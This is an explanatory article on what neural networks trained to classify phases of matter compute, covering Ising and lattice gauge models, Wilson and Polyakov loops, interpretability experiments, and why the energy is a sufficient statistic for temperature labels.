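# What neural networks that classify phases of matter compute: order parameters and gauge-invariant observables

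## What are phases, order parameters and gauge symmetry, and what does a phase classifier see?

A phase of matter is a range of conditions over which a material keeps the same kind of large-scale organisation. Iron, for example, can hold a permanent magnetization only below about 770 °C. Physicists study such changes largely by simulation. A computer generates typical microscopic states of a model, called configurations, and the physicist measures some quantity on each of them. In 2016 several groups began to feed configurations to neural networks instead. A phase classifier is a neural network that takes one configuration and returns the phase the system is in. Many of these classifiers were very accurate, but it remained unclear what physical quantity they compute. That question is easiest to study in models whose phases physicists already understand, and most of the research uses a few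 such models.

### The Ising model

The Ising model is the standard simple model of a magnet. At each site i of a square lattice sits a spin sᵢ, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy function, or Hamiltonian, is

H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of nearest neighbours and J is a positive constant that sets the unit of energy. Two equal neighbours contribute −J and two opposite ones +J, so the energy is lowest when all spins are up or all are down. A lattice of N sites has 2^N configurations, which for a 28 × 28 lattice is about 10^236.

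At temperature T (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1), each configuration occurs with a probability proportional to its Boltzmann weight, e^(−H/T). At low temperature, the few low-energy configurations dominate. At high temperature, the weights are nearly equal, and since almost all configurations are disordered, a typical one looks like noise.

Summing over 10^236 configurations is infeasible, so simulations draw samples from them. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) describes the usual procedure for this model, the Metropolis algorithm. The computer picks a site and calculates from its four neighbours how much flipping that spin would change the energy. If the energy would fall, it flips the spin; if the energy would rise by ΔE, it flips the spin only with probability e^(−ΔE/T). After enough repetitions, the configurations appear with their Boltzmann frequencies.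 Almost everything that follows uses configurations saved from this kind of simulation, called a Monte Carlo simulation.

The magnetization, m = (1/N) Σ sᵢ, is the average of all spins in a configuration. It is the order parameter of the Ising model, meaning a quantity whose average is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. Because up and down are equally likely, m averages to zero over a long enough simulation of a finite lattice, even in the magnetized phase, so physicists usually work with the absolute value |m|. In the disordered phase of a finite lattice, |m| is still of order 1/√N, or a few per cent on a 28 × 28 lattice.

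The two phases meet at the critical temperature T_c = 2J/ln(1+√2), about 2.269 J. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found this value in 1941 by an argument that Wegner (2014) retells in *Duality in generalized Ising models*. Write K for J/T. At high temperature, the sum of all Boltzmann weights can be expanded in closed loops on the lattice, with a factor tanh K for every edge. At low temperature, it can be expanded in the closed boundaries around islands of reversed spins, with a factor e^(−2K) for every edge. On the square lattice, both expansions contain the same function of the factor per edge. If the model has only one transition, it must therefore lie where the two factors are equal, tanh K = e^(−2K), which gives K = 0.4407. Lars Onsager's exact solution of the model later confirmed this value.

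### Global symmetry and gauge symmetry

Reversing every spin in an Ising configuration leaves each product sᵢsⱼ and the energy unchanged. This reversal is a global symmetry, a single operation on the whole lattice that turns one physical state (a magnet that points up) into a different one (a magnet that points down).

Below T_c, a large magnet nevertheless stays in one of the two states, and physicists say that the symmetry is spontaneously broken. It stays there because going from mostly up to mostly down by single flips means passing through configurations in which a boundary between up and down regions stretches across the whole lattice. Each edge of that boundary adds 2J to the energy, so the energy barrier grows with the lattice, and a large magnet practically never crosses it.

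A gauge symmetry is a different sort of thing, although the formulas look alike. The simplest example is the Ising gauge theory, which Wegner introduced in 1971 and which, as Chatterjee (2018), in *Wilson loops in Ising lattice gauge theory*, points out, was the first lattice gauge theory anyone defined. Here the ±1 variables sit on the bonds of the lattice rather than on its sites. They are the link variables, σ. The energy comes from plaquettes, the smallest closed squares of links:

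H = −J Σ σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄

with one term for each plaquette, the product of its four link variables.

Suppose we choose one site and flip every link that ends there. In the plaquette with this site at its lower left corner, let σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and σ₄ be the values of the bottom, right, top and left links. The flip changes the signs of σ₁ and σ₄, so the product stays the same: (−σ₁)σ₂σ₃(−σ₄) = σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄. The other plaquettes around the site also contain exactly two flipped links each, and plaquettes elsewhere contain none, so their products don't change either. We can decide independently at each site whether to flip its links. *Free energy and quark potential in Ising lattice gauge theory* (2023) accordingly describes the model as an Ising model with its global flip symmetry "upgraded" to a local one.

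Physicists regard the configurations before and after such a flip as two descriptions of the same state, and a gauge transformation as a change of description. Similarly, if a country removes two zeros from its currency, every exchange rate with its neighbours changes but nobody becomes richer. The profit or loss from exchanging money through several currencies and back to the first also stays the same, so it is the meaningful quantity.

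A gauge orbit is the set of all configurations that gauge transformations turn into one another. A periodic 16 × 16 lattice has 256 sites and 512 links. There are 2^256 ways to choose which sites to flip at, but flipping at every site reverses each link twice and changes nothing, so each orbit contains half that many distinct configurations, 2^255. About 6 × 10^76 different arrays of numbers therefore describe the same physical state. A gauge-invariant observable, such as the plaquette product, has the same value for every configuration in an orbit.

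An order parameter like the magnetization cannot exist here. A flip at one end of a link reverses the sign of the link variable σ without changing the energy, so every configuration with σ = +1 has an equally probable partner with σ = −1, and the average of σ is zero at every temperature. The Ising magnet also has such partners, under the global flip, but the barrier between them grows with the lattice. In the two-dimensional gauge theory the partners differ in four links, and reversing these one by one never raises the energy by more than 4J, however large the lattice, so the system moves freely between them. This is the idea behind Elitzur's theorem, which rules out the spontaneous breaking of a gauge symmetry. Zhou, Reed and Hayes (2026), in *Lattice Gauge Theory and Wilson-Loop Confinement*, conclude that physicists must look for the phases in non-local, gauge-invariant quantities. The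 quantities must be non-local because, as Wegner shows, no local quantity in these models acquires the long-range order that an order parameter needs.

### Wilson loops

The most important non-local quantity is the Wilson loop, the product of the link variables around a closed path. Like the plaquette, it is gauge-invariant because a flip at a site on the path reverses the signs of two links in the path, and the two sign changes cancel.

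The phases differ in how fast the average of a Wilson loop falls as the loop grows. In the Ising gauge theory, an ordinary loop equals the product of all the plaquettes it encloses, because each interior link occurs in two of them and σ² = 1. If the plaquettes fluctuate roughly independently, the loop's average is the plaquette average raised to the number of enclosed plaquettes, so it falls exponentially with the area. This is called the area law. In three dimensions at low temperature, the fluctuations are mostly isolated reversed links, which change the loop's value only if they lie on the loop. The average then falls exponentially with the loop's length, which is called the perimeter law.

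The machine-learning literature often uses the two-dimensional version. On a large lattice, the average for a loop around A plaquettes is (tanh(J/T))^A, by Wegner's exact formula. At T = J, a single plaquette averages 0.76 and a 4 × 4 loop only 0.013. The area law holds at every temperature above zero, so this model has no phase transition at any finite temperature. All plaquettes equal +1 only at T = 0. Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, therefore trained a network to distinguish configurations at T = 0 from configurations at infinite temperature.

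### Matrices on the links: SU(2) gauge theory

Lattice gauge theories matter to particle physics because Kenneth Wilson used them in 1974 to explain why nobody finds a quark on its own. The strong force requires 3 × 3 matrices as link variables, from the group SU(3). The group SU(2) gives a simpler theory that also confines, and most of the network studies with matrix-valued links use it. Its elements are the 2 × 2 unitary matrices with determinant 1. Four real numbers specify each of them:

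U = a·1 + i(bτ₁ + cτ₂ + dτ₃), with a² + b² + c² + d² = 1

where 1 is the unit matrix and the τ's are the three Pauli matrices, a fixed set of 2 × 2 matrices with zero trace.

A gauge transformation now picks an SU(2) matrix Ω(x) at every site x, again independently, and changes the link from x to its neighbour y by the rule

U(x→y) → Ω(x) U(x→y) Ω(y)†

where the dagger denotes the conjugate transpose, which for these matrices is the inverse. If one multiplies links along a path, the Ω(y)† at the end of one link cancels the Ω(y) at the start of the next, and only the factors at the two ends of the path survive. On a closed path that begins and ends at x, the product P becomes Ω(x) P Ω(x)†. The matrix itself still changes, but its trace does not. The Wilson loop of a matrix theory is therefore the trace of the product.

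The probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(−S), where the action S plays the part that H/T plays in a magnet:

S = β Σ (1 − ½ Re tr U_p)

The sum runs over plaquettes, and U_p is the product of the four links around plaquette p. The lattice coupling is β = 4/g², where g is the interaction strength.

In this theory, an area law means that quarks are confined. A rectangular loop with sides of length R in space and t in time represents a quark and an antiquark that appear, stay a distance R apart for a time t, and annihilate. For long times, the average of the loop behaves as e^(−V(R)t), where V(R) is the energy of the pair. An area law makes V(R) grow in proportion to R, so separating the two takes unlimited energy. Under a perimeter law, V(R) levels off, and they can move apart.

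At non-zero temperature physicists usually rely on another loop. The lattice then has three directions of space and one of time, and the time direction is periodic and short, with N_t sites. The Polyakov loop at a point in space is the trace of the product of all the time links above that point, which closes because the last site in time is next to the first. On a lattice with N_t = 2 it involves just two matrices, and Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, write it out as

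L = 2(a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁)

where the subscripts 0 and 1 denote the two time slices.

The Polyakov loop can serve as an order parameter because of another symmetry, the center symmetry. Multiplying all the time links in one time slice by −1 leaves the action unchanged, because every plaquette contains either none or two of these links, but it changes the sign of every Polyakov loop. No gauge transformation could do that, since the Polyakov loop is gauge-invariant. The center symmetry is therefore an ordinary global symmetry, like the flip of all spins in a magnet, and it can break spontaneously. In the confined phase, Polyakov loops of both signs occur equally often, so their average over space is close to zero. In the deconfined phase, one sign predominates. Boyda, Chernodub and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-learning physics from unphysics*, use the absolute value of this average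 as the order parameter, like |m| in the Ising model, and note that the SU(2) transition is second-order.

The coupling β enters the weights like an inverse temperature, but the deconfined, hot phase lies at large β. This is because the physical temperature is 1/(aN_t), where a is now the lattice spacing, and a larger β makes the spacing smaller.

### How a phase classifier is trained

The standard method is supervised learning, in which a network adjusts its parameters to reproduce given labels. The physicist runs Monte Carlo simulations at many temperatures or couplings and labels each snapshot by the side of the transition it came from, say y = 1 for the ordered side and y = 0 for the disordered side. For each snapshot the network first computes a single number, the log-odds ξ, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−ξ)) that the label is 1. Training changes the network's weights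 step by step so as to reduce the cross-entropy over the n training snapshots:

C = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A network that always predicts p = ½ has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, about 0.693. Confident errors produce much larger losses, such as 4.6 for a snapshot whose label is 1 when the network predicts p = 0.01.

Wetzel and Scherzer's experiments are typical in scale. For the Ising model, they generated 55,000 configurations on a 28 × 28 lattice at eleven evenly spaced temperatures from 0 to 5, and trained only on those below 1.6 and above 2.9. For SU(2), they generated 15,600 configurations on a lattice of 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 sites, trained on couplings between 1 and 1.2 and between 3.3 and 3.5, and tested on the range in between. Because the training data lie far from the transition, they can be labelled without knowing exactly where it is. The point where the average output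 passes ½ then estimates its position. *Deep Learning of the Biswas-Chatterjee-Sen Model* (2025) still uses this method, on a model of how opinions spread. Its network has one output for each phase. After training on a square lattice, it locates the transition on a triangular lattice by the point where the two outputs cross.

Most of this work uses two types of network. In a fully connected network, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as max(z, 0), to the result z. *Interpreting machine learning of topological quantum phase transitions* (Zhang, Ginsparg and Kim, 2020) writes its network, which has one hidden layer, as a non-linear function of a weighted sum of non-linear functions of weighted sums of the inputs xᵢ. The design doesn't encode which sites are neighbours, so the network could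 learn just as well if we shuffled the sites of every snapshot in the same way.

A convolutional network applies the same small array of weights, called a filter, at every position on the lattice, so its design treats all positions alike. The design is also local, because each unit depends only on a patch of the input, called its receptive field. Later layers combine the results from different patches.

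Either way, the input is a list of numbers that includes neither the temperature nor the Hamiltonian. Each Ising snapshot has 784 entries, all +1 or −1. Each SU(2) snapshot has 16,384, because each of the 1,024 sites has four links and four real numbers describe each link.

The classifier's input is also a single snapshot, whereas order parameters and area laws are defined by averages. This hardly matters for the magnetization, because one snapshot already averages over all N spins, but it matters a lot for Wilson loops. In one snapshot of the Ising gauge theory, a given loop is either +1 or −1, so no single loop can display an area law. A classifier that relied on loops would have to pool many of them from across the lattice. Large loops would still be of little use because, as Zhou and colleagues stress, their averages shrink exponentially with area while their fluctuations do not.

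### The question

Training a fully connected network with 100 hidden units on a 28 × 28 lattice produces more than 78,000 weights, none of which has an obvious physical meaning on its own. Zhang and colleagues argue that a predictor of this kind, however accurate, is a poor tool for theoretical physics if nobody can tell which features of the data it combines. Physicists are still designing networks to get around this problem, and *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) presents one for data from experimental quantum simulators.

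A phase classifier is given raw variables and labels, but no formula for the quantity it should compute. The labels record only the temperature or coupling at which each simulation ran, so they do not determine what the network computes. The magnetization separates cold Ising snapshots from hot ones, but other quantities also change with temperature, and the cross-entropy loss does not favour the one a textbook would choose. In a gauge theory, the raw variables are also only one of a vast number of equivalent descriptions of the same state.

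## What do networks trained on Ising configurations compute?

In the first study to look inside a phase classifier, Carrasquilla and Melko found that a network trained on Ising configurations computes the magnetization, the obvious candidate. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units on snapshots from a broad range of temperatures on both sides of T_c. Each hidden unit passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid, the function that turns log-odds into a probability. In the 2016 version of their paper, the network classified 94% of new snapshots correctly on a 10 × 10 lattice and 99% on a 40 × 40 lattice. A classifier that uses the magnetization should improve with lattice size because |m| fluctuates less on a larger lattice, but so do other lattice averages.

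They then gave the trained network snapshots of an Ising magnet on a triangular lattice, where every spin has six neighbours instead of four. On a 30 × 30 lattice, the outputs for the two phases crossed at T = 3.63581 J, about 0.14% below the exact critical temperature of 4J/ln 3 = 3.640957 J. The network could have transferred this well by computing the magnetization, whose definition doesn't depend on which spins are neighbours. It could also have done so by computing the average product of two neighbouring spins, which is similar at the two critical points (0.71 on the square lattice and 0.67 on the triangular one).

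A network of the same design also did well on the antiferromagnet, in which neighbouring spins prefer to be opposite. Its magnetization m is close to zero in both phases, and the order parameter is the average of the spins after reversing every second spin in a chessboard pattern. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every site, so it can compute this average as easily as the ordinary one.

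### A three-neuron network built by hand

To show that the magnetization is enough, Carrasquilla and Melko wrote down a small network without training it. Its three hidden units are perceptrons, which output 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights W and the added constants b, called biases, are

W = 1/(N(1+ε)) × [ (1, 1, …, 1), (−1, −1, …, −1), (1, 1, …, 1) ]

b = ε/(1+ε) × (−1, −1, 1)

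with one row of W for each hidden unit. Every row gives all N spins the same weight, so the sums depend on the snapshot only through m. The inputs to the three units are

(m − ε)/(1+ε), (−m − ε)/(1+ε) and (m + ε)/(1+ε).

The only free parameter is ε, the threshold between 0 and 1 for calling a snapshot magnetized. Two output perceptrons combine the hidden units, with weights (2, 1, −1) for "low temperature" and (−2, −2, 1) for "high temperature".

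| Snapshot | Hidden units | Input to "low" | Input to "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| m > ε (mostly up) | 1, 0, 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| m < −ε (mostly down) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −2 |
| −ε < m < ε (disordered) | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

In each row, only the correct output has a positive input. The third hidden unit is needed for the disordered snapshots, because without it all hidden units would be 0 and neither output would switch on. The network therefore tests whether |m| exceeds ε. On the triangular lattice, this network put the transition at 3.63403 J, almost the same value as the trained network.

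To find out what training produces, Carrasquilla and Melko also trained a network with three sigmoid hidden units on 30 × 30 snapshots, starting from random weights. They plotted the input to each hidden unit against the snapshot's magnetization, m. After training, all three inputs were approximately linear in m, as in the hand-built network.

This is good evidence, but weaker than it looks, because a weighted sum of spins can track m even if its weights are unequal. In a cold snapshot nearly all spins agree, so the sum is close to plus or minus the total of the weights, whatever their pattern. In a hot snapshot the terms largely cancel. On a lattice of 1,024 sites, if the weights are random with a mean one quarter of their standard deviation, the sum for a fully ordered snapshot is about eight times the typical sum for a random one. A plot of the sum against m would look nearly straight,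 even though the individual weights would look like noise.

### How few hidden units are enough?

*Smallest neural network to learn the Ising criticality* (Kim and Kim, 2018) examines the weights of trained networks with 50 hidden units. The training used L2 regularization, a standard precaution against overfitting that adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. When the penalty was strong enough, some hidden units had nearly the same weight at every site, so they computed the magnetization m if the weight was positive and −m if it was negative. The other units had weights close to zero and contributed almost nothing to the output.

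This pattern disappeared with a weaker penalty. The networks still classified about 95% of square-lattice snapshots correctly at every penalty strength, but those with the weakest penalties located the triangular-lattice transition poorly. One therefore could not tell from accuracy on square-lattice snapshots, the kind used for training, whether a network had reduced its input to the magnetization.

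Kim and Kim used the surviving pattern to design a network with two hidden units, whose inputs are m − μ and −m − μ. The sum of their sigmoids does not change when all spins flip. The only trained parameters are μ, which sets the threshold, and Λ, which sets how sharply the output switches there. On the square lattice, this network gave a T_c of 2.267 ± 0.001, compared with an exact value of 2.269. Kim and Kim quote 2.266 ± 0.002 for 100 hidden units, from the published version of Carrasquilla and Melko's paper. On the triangular lattice, the two-unit network gave about 3.637 and the 100-unit network gave 3.65 ± 0.01.

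The two-unit network is simple enough to explain the transfer between lattices. If μ = ln 3, the output is exactly ½ at m = 0. A slightly larger μ moves this point to |m| ≈ 2√(μ − ln 3), the network's threshold. Kim and Kim found analytically and numerically that μ − ln 3 shrinks as L^(−1/4) when the network is trained on lattices of width L. The threshold therefore shrinks as L^(−1/8), as does the typical |m| at the critical temperature. The exponent 1/8, called the scaling dimension of the magnetization, is the same for the square and triangular lattices. The two models belong to the same universality class, meaning that their transitions share all such exponents, so a threshold that shrinks at this rate finds the transition in either of them.

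In three dimensions the exponent is about 0.518, so by this explanation the two-dimensional network should work less well there. Kim and Kim applied it to a cubic lattice and obtained a critical temperature of 4.4695, while a version with the correct exponent gave 4.5115, in agreement with earlier simulations. The two-dimensional network's error is only about 1%, but its output curves for different lattice sizes no longer crossed at a common temperature, as they usually do at a critical point.

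However, transfer also works in cases this explanation does not cover. Bachtis, Aarts and Lucini (2020), in *Mapping distinct phase transitions to a neural network*, trained a convolutional network on the two-dimensional Ising model and used it to find transitions in Potts models, whose spins take q values, and in φ⁴ theory, whose variables are continuous. The transfer worked regardless of universality class. Perhaps a network needs the correct exponent only for precise extrapolation and can find a transition using any reasonable measure of order.

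Two hidden units are not always enough. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) varied the number of hidden units and concluded that snapshots from near the critical point require more of them. This is compatible with Kim and Kim's finding, because they located T_c from outputs averaged over many snapshots, so the individual outputs did not all have to be correct.

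### Cold snapshots without a magnetization

A classifier's errors can show whether it depends on the magnetization. In *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, Suchsland and Wessel (2018) trained a fully connected network with four hidden units on 50,000 snapshots of a 32 × 32 lattice, at temperatures from 1 to 5. It reached 98% accuracy. They plotted each test snapshot by temperature and |m|, and coloured it by whether the network had classified it correctly. A network that only applies a threshold to |m| must misclassify cold snapshots with a small |m| and hot ones with a large |m|. In equilibrium, both are rare except close to T_c.

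The inputs to the four hidden units were again linear in m. One unit was active for snapshots that were mostly down, two for snapshots that were mostly up, and the fourth for snapshots that were disordered or mostly down. The weights feeding these units looked like noise skewed slightly toward one sign, so the units tracked m even though they did not weight all spins equally.

Suchsland and Wessel then changed the data so that magnetization and temperature were no longer linked. Their first snapshots came from the Wolff algorithm, which flips whole clusters of aligned spins at once and produces cold snapshots with almost all spins up or almost all down. The Metropolis algorithm flips single spins and can get stuck at low temperature with half of the lattice up and half down, separated by straight walls that span the system. Such a snapshot is locally well ordered, but its m is near zero.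 The network trained on Wolff snapshots misclassified all of them. This is stronger evidence that the network uses magnetization than any correlation, because classifying these snapshots by magnetization gives the wrong label, and the network gave that same wrong label.

When the training data included the domain-wall snapshots, a network with four hidden units classified about half of them correctly and reached 96% accuracy overall. With 16 hidden units and more of these snapshots in the training data, accuracy rose to about 97%. Each unit's weights then showed a horizontal and a vertical stripe, which crossed at a different place for each unit. Such a unit responds when its stripes lie inside a single domain. The inputs to the hidden units no longer had a clear relation to m, except in strongly magnetized snapshots, and showed traces of a linear relation to the energy.

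A small convolutional network did better, with 99%. It had eight 2 × 2 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 16 units. Some filters averaged the spins in their patch, and most of the others detected boundaries between up and down. Boundary filters can yield the energy. If one filter computes s₁ − s₂ for two neighbouring spins, another computes s₂ − s₁, and each passes on only positive values, as max(z, 0) does, their outputs add up to 0 when the spins agree and 2 when they differ. This sum equals 1 − s₁s₂. Added up over all neighbouring pairs, it gives the energy of the snapshot, apart from an additive constant and a scale factor.

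Suchsland and Wessel conclude that this network combines the energy with the magnetization. They plotted its decisions against those two quantities and found the dividing line at an energy per site of about 1.4 in magnitude, close to the exact value at T_c of −√2 J, or −1.41 J. Domain walls have little effect on a classifier of this kind, because two straight walls across a 32 × 32 lattice raise the energy by only 0.125 J per site.

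A further test by Suchsland and Wessel suggests that the convolutional network uses the energy even when the data contain no domain walls to distort the magnetization. They chose a trial temperature T*, labelled each snapshot by whether it came from above or below T*, trained the network on these labels and recorded its test accuracy, then repeated this for many values of T*. For comparison, they classified the same snapshots with a cutoff on either |m| or the energy. Without domain walls in the data, the network's accuracy stayed close to that of the energy cutoff over the whole range of T*. Above T_c, where |m| changes little with temperature, the network was clearly more accurate than the |m| cutoff. Below T_c, the two cutoffs were about equally accurate, so the results there don't show which quantity the network uses.

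The quantity a network computes can affect the estimate of the transition temperature. Suchsland and Wessel repeated the procedure for the XY model, whose spins can point in any direction in a plane. In that model the transition is at T = 0.893, but the energy changes fastest at about T = 1.1. The convolutional network again computed something close to the energy, so the procedure gave the higher temperature instead of the transition temperature.

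### Networks trained to name the temperature

Tanaka and Tomiya (2016), in *Detection of phase transition via convolutional neural networks*, used finer labels. They trained networks to predict the temperature of an Ising snapshot and noticed that the trained weights changed abruptly near T_c, although the labels did not mark the transition. Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018), in *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, tried to explain this. They took 2,000 snapshots of a 16 × 16 lattice at each of 20 values of K = J/T, so a random guess of K is right 5% of the time.

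Their fully connected network assigned the correct value to 16.8% of the snapshots. In a version with three hidden units, the units' inputs were linear in m or nearly constant, much as in Carrasquilla and Melko's design. The weights from the hidden units to the 20 outputs fell into two groups, one for each phase, and barely varied within a group. The network could therefore distinguish high from low temperatures but do little more. The jump between the two groups of weights is the abrupt change that Tanaka and Tomiya had seen.

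A convolutional network, also with three units before its output layer, reached 35.9%. Kashiwa and colleagues calculate that no method can exceed 40.1% on this task, because snapshots from adjacent temperatures often have the same energy. The network's units followed the energy and not the magnetization. Its output weights changed smoothly with temperature, as the exact free energy of the Ising model predicts, and T_c was visible only in their second derivative, so the phase transition was harder to see than in the less accurate network.

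### Shrinking the receptive field

All these experiments compared parts of a trained network with quantities chosen in advance. Wetzel and Scherzer instead designed a network that let them restrict which functions it could learn and then write the learned function as a formula. Their correlation-probing network has three parts. A convolutional part applies the same function f to every patch of the snapshot. The patch size, called the receptive field, limits which spins f can combine. An averaging layer then takes the mean over all patches, which discards all information about position. A small fully connected part turns this mean into the log-odds ξ and a probability.

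The procedure starts with a patch that covers the whole lattice, so that the network can use any correlation between spins. The patch is then made smaller, with a newly trained network at each size, until the loss rises. The last size before the rise contains what the classification needs. For the Ising model, Wetzel and Scherzer give these cross-entropy losses in the preprint:

| Receptive field | Training loss | Validation loss |
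|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 0.0006 | 0.0232 |
| 1 × 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00000012 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.2015 | 0.1886 |
| Guessing | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |

Going from the whole lattice down to two adjacent spins lowers the validation loss, but going from two spins to one raises it from practically zero to 0.19.

The next step is to find out what the restricted networks compute. With a 1 × 1 patch, f depends on a single spin. Any such function can be expanded in powers of s, but s² = 1, so s³ = s, s⁴ = 1 and so on. All that remains is f(s) = f₀ + f₁s. Averaged over the lattice, this is f₀ + f₁m, and the output can depend on the snapshot only through m. The last part of the network still has to turn m into log-odds, and the formula doesn't say how. Wetzel and Scherzer therefore plotted ξ against |m| for all snapshots and found that the points lay on a line:

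ξ ≈ w|m| + b

where w and b are constants. So the 1 × 1 network classifies by the absolute magnetization. Since its design allowed nothing except a function of m, training contributed only the absolute value and the position of the threshold.

With a 1 × 2 patch, f depends on two adjacent spins, and s² = 1 again removes all higher powers:

f(s₁, s₂) = f₀ + f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₁s₂

The middle terms average to the magnetization and the last to the mean product of neighbours, so this network could use either quantity. Its low loss suggests that the last term matters, because the 1 × 1 network, which could use only the magnetization, did much worse. The plots confirm this, since ξ lay on a line when plotted against the mean product of neighbours and showed no correlation with |m|. That mean product is the energy per site, apart from a constant factor and the sign.

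Because its patches do not overlap, the network measures the energy of only 392 of the lattice's 1,568 neighbouring pairs, all along the same lattice direction. Wetzel and Scherzer extend the result to all pairs by symmetry, which is reasonable because the two directions are equivalent on average.

The loss of 0.19 for the 1 × 1 network is harder to explain. It was trained on snapshots at temperatures up to 1.5 and from 3 upwards. In equilibrium, |m| is about 0.99 at T = 1.5 and usually near 0.1 at T = 3 on a lattice of this size, so a threshold on |m| should separate almost all the snapshots from the two phases. Wetzel and Scherzer generated their snapshots with single-spin flips, which may have left frozen domain walls in some cold snapshots, as in Suchsland and Wessel's experiment. Those snapshots could explain the loss, and so could incomplete training. Either way, the gap between the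 two networks may be due as much to the simulation as to the two phases.

### One set of labels, two quantities

The 1 × 1 and 1 × 2 networks had the same snapshots, labels and loss function but different filter widths. The 1 × 1 network computed the order parameter, and the 1 × 2 network computed the energy. Wetzel (2018), in *Exploring Phase Diagrams with Functional Renormalization and Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore describes the quantities that such networks use as "order parameters and other thermodynamic quantities". The architecture, and to some extent the regularization and the sampling algorithm, determined which quantity a network used.

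The other experiments fit this reading. In the studies by Suchsland and Wessel and by Kashiwa and colleagues, fully connected networks tended to learn the magnetization and convolutional networks the energy. A likely reason is that a fully connected network needs far more hidden units to compute the energy. The magnetization is one weighted sum, which a single hidden unit can compute. The energy consists of products of neighbouring spins, which a convolutional network can compute by reusing a few filters across the lattice. A fully connected network would need separate units for every neighbouring pair. With the two-filter construction above, that would take 4,096 hidden units on a 32 × 32 lattice, and the networks in these studies had at most 100.

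Wetzel and Scherzer reconstructed formulas only for the two restricted Ising networks, so it remains unknown what the unrestricted 28 × 28 network computes. It could have represented the mean product of neighbours exactly, but its validation loss was far higher than both its own training loss and the validation loss of the 1 × 2 network, which suggests overfitting. The restricted networks' losses show that pairs of neighbouring spins contain enough information to classify these snapshots, but a larger network could use something else.

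## Why is the energy often a better answer than the order parameter?

For a magnet in thermal equilibrium, the energy of a snapshot contains all the information the snapshot holds about its temperature, and so about its label. A network that computes the energy can therefore classify snapshots at least as well as one that computes the magnetization or any other quantity. This can be proved in a few lines from the Boltzmann weights.

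### The best possible classifier

Suppose that a particular snapshot x occurs M₁ times in the training data with the label "hot" and M₂ times with the label "cold". If the network gives it a probability p of being hot, these copies contribute −M₁ ln p − M₂ ln(1 − p) to the cross-entropy loss, apart from a constant factor. This is smallest at p = M₁/(M₁ + M₂). With unlimited data and equally many snapshots in each class, the best output is therefore

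p(x) = P₁(x) / (P₁(x) + P₂(x))

where P₁(x) and P₂(x) are the probabilities of the snapshot in the hot and the cold simulation. Arnold and Schäfer (2022), in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, derive this formula for phase classifiers. Statisticians call such a classifier Bayes-optimal, because no other classifier makes fewer errors on average.

In equilibrium, P(x) = e^(−βE(x))/Z, where E(x) is the energy of the snapshot, Z is the sum of all Boltzmann weights, and β now stands for the inverse temperature 1/T. The best log-odds for "hot" are then

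ξ = ln(P₁/P₂) = (β₂ − β₁)E(x) + ln(Z₂/Z₁)

The last term is the same for every snapshot, so the snapshot affects the result only through its energy. The energy is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains all the information in the snapshot about the label. The magnetization also varies with temperature, but it adds no information about the label once the energy is known, because snapshots with equal energy are equally probable at any given temperature.

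If the cold class is at T = 1.6 and the hot class is at T = 2.9, with J = 1, then β₂ − β₁ = 0.625 − 0.345 = 0.28, so each added unit of energy raises the log-odds of "hot" by 0.28. Reversing one spin in an aligned region raises the energy by 8 and the log-odds by 2.24, which multiplies the odds by about 9. Reversing a spin with two up and two down neighbours changes the magnetization by the same amount but does not change the energy or the log-odds.

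On a 28 × 28 lattice, Onsager's solution gives a constant term of about 340, which leads to these values:

| Snapshot | Energy | Absolute magnetization | Log-odds for "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spins aligned | −1,568 | 1 | −99 |
| Typical at T = 1.6 | −1,512 | 0.98 | −84 |
| 14 isolated reversed spins | −1,456 | 0.96 | −68 |
| Half up, half down, two straight walls | −1,456 | 0 | −68 |
| Typical at T = 2.9 | −674 | about 0.1 | +151 |

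The snapshot with 14 reversed spins and the one with two walls have the same energy, so the best classifier gives them the same output and is practically certain that both are cold. A threshold on |m| would put the snapshot with walls in the hot class. (If a simulation gets stuck in such states, its data no longer follow the Boltzmann weights, and the energy is no longer exactly sufficient.)

At these two temperatures, the log-odds are typically so far from zero that the best classifier almost never errs. In equilibrium, a threshold on |m| almost never errs either. When the training temperatures are this far apart, the energy therefore has only a tiny advantage, and a network that computes the energy reaches almost the same loss as one that computes the magnetization. The advantage matters when the temperatures are close together, especially above T_c, where |m| hardly changes with temperature.

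The energy is sufficient when the class labels depend only on temperature. If the temperature is fixed and the two classes differ in an external magnetic field h, the field adds a term −hΣsᵢ to E/T. The same calculation then gives log-odds of (h₁ − h₂)Σsᵢ plus a constant, so the magnetization is sufficient. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping out phase diagrams with generative classifiers*, state the general rule: if E/T is a sum of adjustable parameters, each multiplied by some function of the configuration, those functions together are sufficient for the parameters. For an Ising model with different horizontal and vertical couplings, these functions are the two sums of neighbour products, one for each direction.

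### Several temperatures under one label

Most experiments pool snapshots from many temperatures under each label. P₁ and P₂ are then averages over the pools, and the log-odds become

ξ = ln[(1/n₁) Σ_hot e^(−β_k E)/Z_k] − ln[(1/n₂) Σ_cold e^(−β_k E)/Z_k]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of temperatures in the two pools. This still depends on the snapshot only through E, although the relation is no longer a straight line. Its slope is the average β of the cold pool minus the average β of the hot pool, where each temperature counts in proportion to its probability of producing a snapshot with energy E. Every cold β exceeds every hot β, so the slope is always positive, and the best classifier is still a threshold on the energy. A surplus of snapshots in one class only adds a constant.

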